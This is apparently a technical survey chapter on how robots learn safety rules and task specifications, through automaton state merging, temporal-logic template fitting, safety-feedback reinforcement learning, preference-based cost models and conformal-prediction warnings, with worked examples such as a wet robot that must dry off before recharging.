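In an environment, "equivalent to the target" means equivalent on the runs that are possible there. In the taxi game, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, then deliver" are the same rule, because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up, so no number of labels from that game can distinguish them. The algorithm returned the target formula itself in 85 of 100 runs with arbitrary sequences but in only 30 of 80 runs in the environments. Many of the other formulas learned in the environments could differ from the target in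 an environment with different doors, keys or passengers. Labelling runs from the new environment would reveal the difference, but reuse that needs new feedback is no longer zero-shot.

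## Inferring an automaton from a fixed set of demonstrations or comparisons

Often the learner has only a fixed set of records, such as logs of an underwater vehicle's past missions, and nobody to ask about doubtful cases. If no log shows a wet robot recharging, the learner can't tell whether the operators avoided this on purpose or never had a reason to do it.

Many automata fit any such set of records. If all the runs are acceptable, choosing the simplest automaton gives one with a single state that accepts everything. Forbidden runs would exclude that automaton, but the simplest one is then hard to find. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a set of labelled sequences is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the data grow.

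### Merging states in a tree of runs

State merging is the usual shortcut. The learner first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a recorded run, and then merges pairs of states that seem to play the same role. Suppose the records contain four acceptable runs of the wet robot, "r", "d r", "w d r" and "w w d r", where w again stands for water, d for dryer and r for recharge. Their prefix tree has ten states and accepts only these four runs.

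All generalisation comes from the merges. Once two states are one, whatever followed either of them may follow both. If the merged state has two arrows for the same event, the learner also merges the states they lead to, so that the automaton stays deterministic. Three merges give a good result here:

- The state after "d" merges with the initial state, because a dryer does nothing to a dry robot.
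- The state after "w w" merges with the state after "w", because a second puddle changes nothing.
- The state after "w d" merges with the initial state, because the robot is dry again.

Three states remain. The table shows where each event leads and how often it occurs in the four runs:

| State | water | dryer | recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | wet (2) | dry (1) | finished (4) |
| wet | wet (1) | dry (2) | no arrow |

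The wet state has no arrow for recharging, so the automaton rejects "w r".

Suppose the learner instead merges the state after "w" with the initial state. Recharging was allowed from the initial state, so it is now also allowed after "w". The automaton therefore accepts "w r" and no longer enforces the rule. It still accepts all four recorded runs, and further merges reduce it to two states, one fewer than the correct automaton has.

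The frequencies give little protection against this mistake. In the tree, one of the four runs recharges straight from the initial state, and neither of the two runs that reach "w" recharges next. If a wet robot had the same 1/4 chance of recharging next as a dry one, two visits would still show no recharge with probability $(3/4)^2 \approx 56\%$. It would take 11 such visits to bring that probability below 5%. A single record of "w r" labelled as forbidden would prevent the mistake, because the learner could then reject any merge that makes the automaton accept it.

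### Keeping a known safety rule while learning the task

In *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2021) used a hand-written safety rule instead of forbidden examples and learned only the task and the demonstrator's preferences.

The result is a probabilistic automaton, in which every transition has a probability and every state has a probability of stopping there. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities and the stopping probability of its final state, and the automaton accepts the run if this product is above zero. In one example, an underwater vehicle has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish. A run consisting of an empty step, the shipwreck, another empty step and the fish has probability $0.8 \times 0.15 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.0192$. Watanabe and colleagues assume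 that people more often demonstrate the behavior they prefer, so a higher probability indicates a stronger preference.

The probabilities come from counts like those in the table above. A wet robot went to the dryer on two of three occasions, so that transition gets probability 2/3. The algorithm keeps a core of settled states, at first just the root of the tree, and considers the children of the core one at a time. If a child is compatible with a core state, the algorithm merges the two. Otherwise, it adds the child to the core. Algorithms test compatibility differently. ALERGIA statistically compares the frequencies at the two states, while MDI, which Watanabe and colleagues use, tries the merge and keeps it if a score for the whole automaton improves. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily states merge, and how to choose its value is an open problem.

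There are two ways to add the safety rule. The simpler is to learn the automaton first and then delete every transition that would break the rule, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This always gives a safe automaton, but it can distort the preferences. In the wet-robot example, the overmerged two-state automaton gives recharge a probability of 0.4 and water and dryer 0.3 each. Deleting recharge for a wet robot leaves water and dryer at 0.5 each, although the demonstrators chose the dryer twice as often as water.

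The second way applies the rule during merging. The algorithm runs each prefix in the tree through the safety automaton and tags the prefix's tree state with the safety state that the prefix reaches. Two tree states can merge only if their tags match. The initial state has the tag "dry" and the state after "w" has the tag "wet", so the merge that erased the rule can no longer happen.

The learned automaton provably accepts no run that breaks the rule, provided that every demonstration obeyed it. The safety automaton is deterministic, so the same tag followed by the same event always leads to the same next tag. The tags therefore stay consistent through every merge, including the merges that determinism forces further down the tree, and every path through the learned automaton corresponds to a path through the safety automaton. Because the demonstrations obeyed the rule, no tag in the original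 tree is "violated". Merging never creates new tags, so no path through the learned automaton reaches a violation.

### Five demonstrations and one parameter

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on the wet-robot grid with five demonstrations taken from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and no safety rule provided, the algorithm learned from the demonstrations alone an automaton that requires a wet robot to dry off before charging. But the automaton also requires the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the dryer, because the robot did so in every demonstration with a dryer. On a map where no charger is that close to a dryer, a wet robot could never complete the task under this automaton.

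With $\alpha = 4$ and the same five demonstrations, the algorithm returned a two-state automaton with a loop for water on the initial state. This automaton requires only that the robot reach a charger, so the drying rule is lost, as in the wrong merge above. Whether the robot learned a safety rule therefore depended on $\alpha$, and nobody knows how to choose its value.

Adding a hand-written safety formula at $\alpha = 4$ fixed this. Deleting unsafe transitions after learning gave 13 states and 36 transitions. Checking tags during merging gave a much smaller automaton, with an average error in the probabilities of runs of $7.42 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $1.65 \times 10^{-3}$. In further trials with more demonstrations, every automaton learned with the tags satisfied the formula. However, the guarantee covers only the formula as written, which is weaker than the drying rule. The formula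 prohibits lava, but it lets a wet robot charge without visiting a dryer if the robot has first waited ten steps.

### New maps, new robots and moving obstacles

The 2021 planner uses a learned automaton on a map by pairing each location with each automaton state and connecting pairs that are one action apart. Each connection has length $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the corresponding transition, so the shortest path to an accepting state is the most preferred run that the map allows. The planner repeats its search for a new map or a robot that moves differently.

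In the underwater experiment, a program sampled 1,000 runs from a known automaton that favours visiting the shipwreck first. The algorithm recovered the automaton's structure exactly and its probabilities to within 0.02. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the planner sent the vehicle to the fish first, which the task also allows. On the charging grid, one automaton gave correct plans both for a map where lava forced the robot to a different charger and for a robot that could only move diagonally.

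The vehicle also avoided coral, as it was supposed to. The learned automaton excludes coral because it has no transition for an event that never occurs in the demonstrations. If seaweed were a named event and also never occurred in them, the automaton would exclude a patch of it too, even if it were harmless.

In the extended version of 2026, Watanabe and colleagues let the surroundings move, modelling the task as a game in which the robot and its environment take turns. They search for strategies that complete the task whatever the environment does. Since saving energy can conflict with the demonstrator's preferences, the algorithm computes the best available trade-offs. When the fish swim freely, one strategy guarantees energy use of at most 40. Another may use up to 59 but follows the demonstrator's preferences more closely. In 1,000 simulated games against random moves, the robot always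 completed the task within the guaranteed limits. Finding the trade-offs took 18 minutes on a laptop for a game with 5,328 states. The guarantee holds only if the model includes every move the fish can make.

The method also works on a physical robot arm, which learned to build a small arch from nine demonstrations, one of them three times as long as the best. The learned automaton had four states and reproduced the fastest way to build the arch.

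### Scoring rules by what random behaviour would achieve

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had used the same five demonstrations for the opposite purpose. Their robot already knows its task, which is to reach a charger and avoid lava, and has to infer the rule about drying off. The algorithm takes a list of candidate rules and compares how often the demonstrations satisfy each one with how often random actions would. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $p$ the fraction of them that satisfy a candidate and $q$ the probability that random actions satisfy it. The candidate's score is

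$$\exp\left(n\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]\right)$$

if $p \ge q$, and zero otherwise. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, this simplifies to $(1/q)^n$. The rule that allows everything has $q = 1$ and scores 1, however many demonstrations there are. A rule that random actions satisfy half the time scores $2^5 = 32$ after five demonstrations. The algorithm can therefore reject "everything is allowed" without any forbidden examples, because it assumes that demonstrators act with a purpose and that their regularities are unlikely to be accidents.

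Faulty demonstrations do less damage here than in the proof about tags. If one of the five demonstrations breaks the rule, its score falls from 32 to about 2.6, which is still higher than the score of 1 for the rule that allows everything. The method is weakest for rare hazards. If random actions break a rule in only 1% of runs, five perfect demonstrations give that rule a score of $(1/0.99)^5 \approx 1.05$, barely above 1. The drying rule would have this problem if the water were far from the usual routes.

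Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues generated 930 candidate rules from a small grammar. Computing $q$ is the slowest step, but the algorithm had to do it for only 172 of them. It could skip the rest because a stricter rule is never easier to satisfy by chance, so among nested rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, the strictest scores highest. After 95 seconds it returned exactly the rule against recharging while wet. The researchers also report that the robot can follow this rule and still complete its original task, even after someone removes a charging tile.

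The same preference for strict rules would favor accidental habits if they were on the list. The habit of charging one step after drying was not on it, because the grammar has no operator for "next". State merging needed no such list and took less than 0.01 seconds on these demonstrations, but it learned the habit. Scoring also requires a model of the environment to compute $q$. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) revises the scoring for settings where actions have random outcomes.

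### Automata from recorded comparisons

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adapts RPNI, a standard state-merging algorithm, to learn from comparisons between runs. The resulting automaton represents an order of preference over goals instead of a division into allowed and forbidden runs. The algorithm provably finds the smallest correct automaton if the data form a "characteristic sample", meaning roughly that they contain enough comparisons to expose every wrong merge. People who only record their preferences cannot ensure this. The paper leaves it to future work to ask people for well-chosen comparisons.

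*Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (2025) builds a weighted finite automaton from people's comparisons of pairs of robot behaviours in Minigrid, a collection of small simulated grid worlds. The automaton has numbers on its transitions, so it gives each run a score instead of only accepting or rejecting it. During reinforcement learning, it tracks the agent's progress through a task whose steps must come in a certain order, and rewards that progress. The agents learned tasks that they failed to learn without it. Getting preferences from people is an advance on the simulated teachers used in most query-based experiments, but the automaton describes a task, and the agent still has to train a policy.

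In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) take an approach similar to that of Watanabe and colleagues. They start from a temporal-logic formula and learn from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations how much weight to give its parts, while preserving a safety guarantee. Like state merging with tags, their method learns what people prefer within an existing safety rule. They tested it on robot navigation and on data from Formula 1 races.

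### How well people catch mistakes in a rule

A common argument for automata and logical formulas is that a person can read and correct the learned rule. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that designers and demonstrators inspect the learned automaton to help them choose $\alpha$. An expert might well notice that a two-state diagram is missing a drying rule. But a mismatch between a formula and the intended rule can be easy to miss, as one of their own formulas shows. In an experiment on mixing cocktails, a robot pours three liquors while a person sometimes borrows a bottle. The safety rule, as stated in English, is that the third liquor must never come before the other two. The formula only prohibits pouring either of the first two in the step immediately after the third, so it permits a run that pours the third, does something else for one step and then pours the first.

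*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) measured how well people find such mistakes. The 62 participants saw starting positions for a game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, which can express time limits. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they answered 45% of 30 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Translating the formula into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

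Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, which is the more dangerous case to get wrong, they missed this more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop checking once they find one winning plan. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable and found that none had tested that claim on people.

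In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, had people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw three winning runs before they could call a specification valid, or one losing run before they could call it invalid. One group also got feedback on whether their runs met the specification. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%:

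| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra time was significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. Without feedback, 34% of the runs that participants drew did not meet the specification. Drawing correct runs did not always help. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly drawn runs more often than right answers did. This fits the suspicion that people stop looking after they find a few good plans. One participant found a better strategy, which was to imagine a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

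Neither study tested automaton diagrams, and both asked about reaching a goal as well as avoiding harm, so the percentages may not apply to a three-state safety rule. The most common error in the first study is still the one that matters for such a rule, because approving a specification that permits a losing plan is the same mistake as approving an automaton that permits a wet recharge. This mistake can affect the hand-written rule as much as the learned one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of misconceptions about linear temporal logic, points out that software applies a misunderstood formula exactly as written.

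Hurley and colleagues suggest having software search for edge cases and show them to the person. The query-based methods already search for runs on which two candidates disagree, and the same search would work on the automata learned with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 4$. The person would then judge one run instead of a whole diagram. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that its participants matched single runs to formulas more accurately than participants in Siu and colleagues' own study judged whole specifications, although the *Little Tricky Logic* participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. The person's verdict on an edge case answers a membership query, so the most promising way to check a passively learned rule is to ask the person such queries.

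## Learning from runs that people label safe or unsafe

Queries and demonstrations can identify an automaton when a task involves a handful of named events. When it involves positions, speeds and distances, researchers more often learn a cost function or the unknown numbers in a formula, usually from recorded runs that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. Each run gets only one label, even if it lasts a thousand steps, so the learner has to work out which steps were responsible. This problem is called credit assignment.

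Suppose the true rule is that a cleaning robot must stay out of the stairwell, and a person labels three runs:

| Run | Label |
|---|---|
| hall, kitchen | safe |
| hall, landing, stairwell | unsafe |
| kitchen, landing, stairwell | unsafe |

We assume for now that each place is either safe or unsafe by itself. The safe run then shows that the hall and the kitchen are safe. Each unsafe run contains at least one forbidden place, so the landing, the stairwell or both must be forbidden. We cannot tell which from these labels, because the robot never visited the landing without going on to the stairwell. If the person labelled a fourth run, "hall, landing, bedroom", as safe, we would know that only the stairwell is forbidden.

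The assumption fails for the wet robot, whose rule depends on the order of events and not on any single tile.

### Fitting the numbers in a temporal-logic template

Someone who knows the form of the rule can reduce the problem to a few unknown numbers. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with templates in signal temporal logic. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot earns reward by driving fast around a circle, but it must not cross a boundary on the left or one on the right. The template is

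$$G\,\neg\big((x < a) \lor (x > b)\big),$$

where $G$ means "always", $x$ is the robot's position, and $a$ and $b$ are unknown.

Signal temporal logic gives every run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Here the robustness is the robot's smallest margin to either boundary during the run. If $b$ is 1.0, a run that gets no further right than 0.9 has a robustness of 0.1, and a run that reaches 1.1 has a robustness of −0.1, provided both stay well clear of the left boundary. Only the leftmost and rightmost positions in a run affect its robustness, which makes credit assignment easy. If a safe run reached 0.9, an unsafe run reached 1.1, and other safe runs went at least as far left as the unsafe one, then $b$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

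The algorithm alternates between fitting the safety formula and training a policy. It starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs that an expert picks from old records, and looks for parameter values that minimise the average of the share of safe runs that the formula rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts. It searches with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next values to try. A reinforcement learner then trains a policy, which incurs a cost of 1 at every step that violates the formula. The expert labels 50 runs of this policy, the algorithm adds them to its data, and the loop repeats until 90% of the new runs are safe (75% in the hardest task).

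A program that had the true formula played the expert in all three experiments:

| Task | True rule | Learned rule | Cost per episode with no rule / learned rule / true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | stay between −1.20 and 1.00 | stay between −0.93 and 1.064 | 390.3 / 8.39 / 1.41 |
| Goal | avoid eight round hazards | hazard centres off by 0.03 to 0.60 | 48.8 / 24.3 / 4.9 |
| Half cheetah | speed at most 3.21 | speed at most 3.35 | 957.6 / 0.62 / 1.67 |

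The loop took an average of nine, 17 and six rounds, so the program labelled roughly 300 to 900 runs per task.

The left boundary of the circle illustrates that the loop does not correct a learned boundary that is too strict. The policy stays well inside the true boundary, so every run is safe and the loop ends without revealing the mistake. If the learned boundary is too lenient, the reward leads the policy to cross the true boundary, and the resulting unsafe labels correct the mistake.

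The other two tasks show that a rule can look accurate on the old task and still be wrong. The learned speed limit is 4% too high, but it classified every run in a labelled data set correctly, presumably because no run had a top speed between the true limit and the learned one. In the goal task, the learned formula misclassified only 5.3% of runs, but one of its circles is centred 0.6 away from the centre of the true hazard. Both have a radius of 0.4, so the learned circle covers only about a seventh of the hazard and would give little protection to a robot that is often in that corner.

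Yifru and Baheri did not reuse a learned formula on a second task. The speed limit does not depend on the room's layout, so it could apply to any task the same robot does, whereas the eight circles are specific to one room.

They also supplied the correct template each time. Suppose the template for the circle task had included only the right boundary, and half of the unsafe runs crossed the left one but otherwise looked like safe runs. The best setting would put $b$ at its true value, accept all the safe runs and wrongly accept half of the unsafe ones. The average of the two error rates would stay at 25% no matter how many runs the expert labelled. The policy could also cross the left boundary without penalty, so the share of safe runs might never reach 90%, in which case the loop would not end.

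The designer would notice that only if the old task gave the robot a reason to go left. Otherwise, the one-sided rule would fit every label but offer no protection on a new task that took the robot left.

### Giving every state the label of its run

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) does not use a template. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), trains a neural network to estimate the probability $p(s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. The evaluator watches a whole run and then labels segments of it, which can range from one step to the entire run. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Its probability of being safe is therefore the product of the probabilities at each step, and the obvious way to train the network is to maximise the likelihood of the labels.

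This breaks down for long segments because the product collapses. Even if every step has a 99% chance of being safe, a 500-step run has a probability of $0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$. When Chirra and colleagues tried it, the training signal either vanished or exploded. They therefore replace the probability that a segment is unsafe, $1 - \prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$, with $\prod_t (1 - p(s_t,a_t))$, the probability that every step in it is unsafe. In effect, each state inherits the label of its segment, and the network learns an ordinary classification with some wrong labels. Unsafe states always get the right label, while safe states get a mixture. If a state occurs $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

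$$p = \frac{g}{g+b},$$

and RLSF treats the state as forbidden if this is below one half.

In the stairwell example, the hall and the kitchen each score 1/2, so RLSF allows them. The landing and the stairwell score 0, so it forbids them. Adding the safe run "hall, landing, bedroom" proves that the landing is harmless, but raises its score only to 1/3, so RLSF still forbids it. RLSF allows the landing only after a second safe run crosses it. The surrogate makes training stable by ignoring part of what can be inferred from a safe label.

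If the labels are correct and the feedback covers every state, the ideal learned cost function never marks an unsafe state as safe, though it may mark safe states as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy that stays within the cost limit under this function also does so under the true one. The coverage condition is the weak point for reuse, because a new task can take the robot into states that the feedback never covered, where the network has to extrapolate.

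Excess caution can also be hard to unlearn. A policy that avoids the landing produces no safe runs across it, so the learner gets no evidence that crossing it is safe. Chirra and colleagues suspect that a loop like this caused the overly cautious policies they got when they kept only recent feedback. If a new task then requires crossing the landing, the learned rule makes the task impossible, even though the true rule allows it.

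To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only runs with enough novel states. It multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives similar states the same short binary code. A state is novel if no state in a labelled run has the same code. RLSF automatically requests fewer labels as the policy stabilizes. In a comparison that gave each method about 2,000 labelled runs, choosing runs by novelty worked better than choosing them at random or choosing those on which the network was least certain.

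A script supplied all the labels using the true cost function. Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts the weight on costs until the policy meets its cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian had direct access to the true costs. In seven of 11 simulated control tasks, RLSF's average return was roughly 80% of the return from PPO-Lagrangian's best run. In three motorway scenarios (a blocked lane, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic), RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian and much safer than a policy trained on reward alone.

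The amount of feedback varied widely between tasks. A circle task needed about 890 labels, one per run. In the tasks with small obstacles and in the driving scenarios, the script labelled every step. For one obstacle task, it labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps. A person could not label that many steps, and these results do not show that whole-run labels are enough for the harder tasks.

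RLSF is one of the few methods of this kind with a reuse experiment. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with Point, a simple simulated robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards on a flat surface. They kept the function fixed while training Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch. The cost function used only the sensor readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles, and no readings about the robot's own body:

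| Task | Measure | True cost function | Cost function learned with Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | cost (limit 40) | 40.86 | 37.31 |

Doggo was slightly safer with the learned function and earned 17% to 26% less reward, which fits the bias towards caution. The constraint was reused on a new robot without further feedback, but the task stayed the same and Doggo needed a newly trained policy.

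### Budgets and hidden memory

Some rules limit a total. If a person tolerates 25 seconds of speeding but not 26, no single second is unsafe by itself. RLSF must be given that limit in advance. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns both the limit and how much each step adds to the total from labels on whole runs.

After each step, Low and Kumar's model estimates the probability that the run so far is safe. The score of a step is the new estimate divided by the previous one. If the estimates after four steps are 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.29, the scores are 0.99, 0.99, 0.31 and 0.97, so the third step accounts for most of the drop. Multiplying the scores gives the estimate for the whole run, which is why labels for whole runs are enough to train the model. Low and Kumar cap each score at 1 so that the estimate never rises, because later steps cannot make an unsafe run safe. The policy must keep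 the sum of the logarithms of the scores, averaged over runs, above $\log 0.9$, which is meant to make at least 90% of runs safe.

A script labelled a run unsafe if its total cost exceeded 25. The trained policies kept their average cost below 25 in all 12 simulated tasks. Their returns were usually somewhat lower than those of PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs, for example 43.2 against 46.6 in a circle task and 2,373 against 3,008 for the half cheetah. In the eight tasks with the most detailed results, the script labelled about 2,700 to 5,800 runs during training, in addition to a data set that Low and Kumar used to prepare the model.

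The inferred cost was typically highest in the five steps just after the total passed 25. The same collision therefore counts for much more near the limit than early in the run. This is a reasonable interpretation of the labels, but it makes the scores hard to reuse. If a new job takes twice as long, a person may accept a larger total, and the old labels contain no information about that. Low and Kumar evaluated each model on the task it was trained for.

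At every step, the model updates a "safety summary vector", a list of numbers that tracks what has already happened. This builds on *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), where "non-Markovian" means that a rule depends on history. In that paper, a recurrent neural network computes each hidden vector from the previous one, the current state and the action. A further layer outputs the log-probability that the step is safe, and the sum of these values is the log-probability that the whole run is safe. If 99 steps contribute −0.001 each and one contributes −5, the total is about −5.1, which corresponds to a 0.6% chance that the run is safe. The labels came from a preset history-dependent criterion that neither the network nor the policy could access.

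For the wet robot, the hidden vector has to serve the same purpose as the automaton's states. It must change when the robot steps in water and stay changed until the robot reaches a dryer. An automaton stays in its wet state for as long as necessary, but a recurrent network only approximates this and could stop recording that the robot is wet in a corridor longer than any in its training runs.

The network takes raw states as input, so nobody has to choose an alphabet or build an event labeller. But raw states also make what it learns specific to the old building. If it has learned which coordinates are wet, it will be wrong once the puddle moves. The network is also much harder than an automaton to read or to combine with other rules.

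In both approaches, the policy needs the memory as an extra input. Low and Kumar found that a policy without the hidden vector could not fully follow a history-dependent rule. This matches Goodall and Belardinelli's warning about policies that see only the environment's state.

### Why comparisons understate rare, severe costs

Comparisons can help to identify an automaton, as in Shah and colleagues' work, but researchers also use them to fit numerical costs. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in cost into a probability of preference. If runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ have total costs $C(\tau_1)$ and $C(\tau_2)$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ is

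$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}}.$$

The probability is 50% when the two runs have equal costs and 99.3% when their costs differ by 5. Training adjusts the costs until the model predicts people's answers well. A safe or unsafe label can be treated as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that this model learns the order of the runs but not how far apart their costs are. Once two costs differ by 5, the model predicts the answer almost perfectly, so training does little to move them further apart. The order is enough to choose the better of two runs, but a limit on the average cost also depends on the sizes of the costs. Safety costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few runs are far worse than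 the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle may end up in a position where it hits several more.

Suppose nine runs out of ten have a safety cost of 10 each, the tenth has a cost of 150, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 24, so the policy is unsafe. A Bradley-Terry model might assign −2 to each of the nine mild runs and +6 to the severe one. It ranks every pair correctly and puts every run on the correct side of its limit of 0, but its average is −1.2, so the policy appears safe. If two in ten runs are severe on a new task, the true average rises to 38, but the learned average rises only to −0.4, which is still below the model's limit.

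To fix this, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" to the standard training loss, so that it pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above a margin $\delta$ instead of above 0. They prove that, given the same starting values and learning rate, their version assigns a higher cost to every unsafe run than the standard one does after any number of training steps. They also reward the model for spreading its costs out, which gives the policy a clearer signal. They first train the model on existing runs, then refine it with a small number of new labels while the policy learns.

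A script answered the comparisons and supplied the labels in the robot and driving experiments. The table gives the true average cost of the trained policies in three navigation tasks, with the return in brackets:

| Task (cost limit) | True costs known | Bradley-Terry | With dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push (35) | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) | 20.1 (1.1) |
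| Button (40) | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

Policies trained with the standard model exceeded the cost limit in all three tasks, and adding the dead zone brought the cost back below it. The models' accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In the button task, the standard model classified 82% of runs correctly and the version with the dead zone 80%, but only the standard model led to a policy that exceeded the limit.

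The RLSF column confirms the concern about step-by-step labels. Chirra and colleagues had used such labels in the goal task and earned almost as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's low returns here to feedback on longer segments, which makes it forbid too much. (They group RLSF with the Bradley-Terry methods, although Chirra and colleagues' algorithm uses no comparisons.)

The proof shows that the dead zone makes the learned tail heavier, but not that the tail becomes as heavy as the true one. With noise-free answers, the comparisons and labels are the same whether the severe run has a cost of 150 or 1,500, so they can't determine the right value of $\delta$. In the goal task, a margin of 1 worked best, 0.1 was too small, and 2 made the policy overly cautious. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ until the model predicts the observed share of unsafe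 runs. In the ten-run example, the model already predicts the correct share, one in ten, so the algorithm would leave $\delta$ unchanged. A designer who wants to limit average harm would do better to ask people how bad the worst runs are.

Li and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels. They trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on an existing data set in which people had compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the resulting answers for harmlessness in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.5% for the standard method. None of the experiments reused a learned cost function on a new task.

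### Stop signals and calibrated warnings

When a person stops a run as soon as it looks dangerous, the learner has much less work to do to find which states made the run unsafe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses such stops to build a warning system. The person watches recordings or simulations of a robot, and the algorithm stores the state at each stop and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance $r$ of a stored state. People can stop a run before any harm occurs, in which case the warning reflects how cautious they are.

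The choice of $r$ uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of past cases into an error guarantee for the next one. Let $N$ be the number of stops and $\epsilon$ the share of dangerous runs that the user is willing to miss. The algorithm measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances, and sets $r$ to the one in position

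$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

With 25 stops and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this is the 21st smallest distance. The argument rests on symmetry: if the next stop comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking. It therefore falls within $r$ of a stored state with a probability of at least $21/26 \approx 81\%$. Feldman and colleagues prove that

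$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{the run becomes unsafe}) \le \epsilon.$$

This guarantee holds for any measure of distance and any number of stops, although $\epsilon$ cannot be smaller than $1/(N+1)$, or about 4% with 25 stops. It is an average over the sets of stops the person might have provided, so a particular warning system can do somewhat worse. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that sounded the alarm everywhere would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues compare the distance to the nearest stop with the distance to the nearest state from a safe run.

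They used human labels to test the warning on a camera-guided drone that had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The system compared compressed camera images instead of positions. Over 20 random splits of the data, the average share of bad flights that triggered no alarm stayed below the chosen $\epsilon$.

Treating the warning region as a forbidden zone can shift crashes to places the region doesn't cover. In another simulation by Feldman and colleagues, a drone crossed a room with four obstacles that its controller could not detect. The simulator ended each run on collision, so no person gave labels. The original controller crashed in 52% of runs. When told to avoid the warning region, it still crashed in 32%, mostly at the corners of obstacles, where the region had gaps. Avoiding the region had changed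 where the drone crashed, so the earlier stops no longer represented the new crashes. Crashes fell to 14% when the drone kept its original controller until the planned path entered the region, and then steered towards a recorded safe run. In tests with 30 flights over six navigation tasks, human feedback on simulated flights also made a real drone's controller safer.

A change of task can break the same assumption. The guarantee requires future stops to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and that distribution depends on where the robot starts, where it goes and how it moves. The human's standard of safety can stay exactly the same while the typical failures change. If $d$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of stops (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap), the share of dangerous runs without an alarm can rise from at most $\epsilon$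 to as much as

$$\epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}(2d - d^2).$$

With 25 stops, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 0.25$, the bound is already about 47%. This is the worst case, and the actual loss depends on whether the old stops cover the new kinds of failure. Feldman and colleagues varied how often the drone started in the upper half of the room, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. When a quarter or half of the starts during data collection were in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every later mixture of starts. When all the starts during data collection were in the lower half, the miss rate rose sharply as upper starts became more common later.

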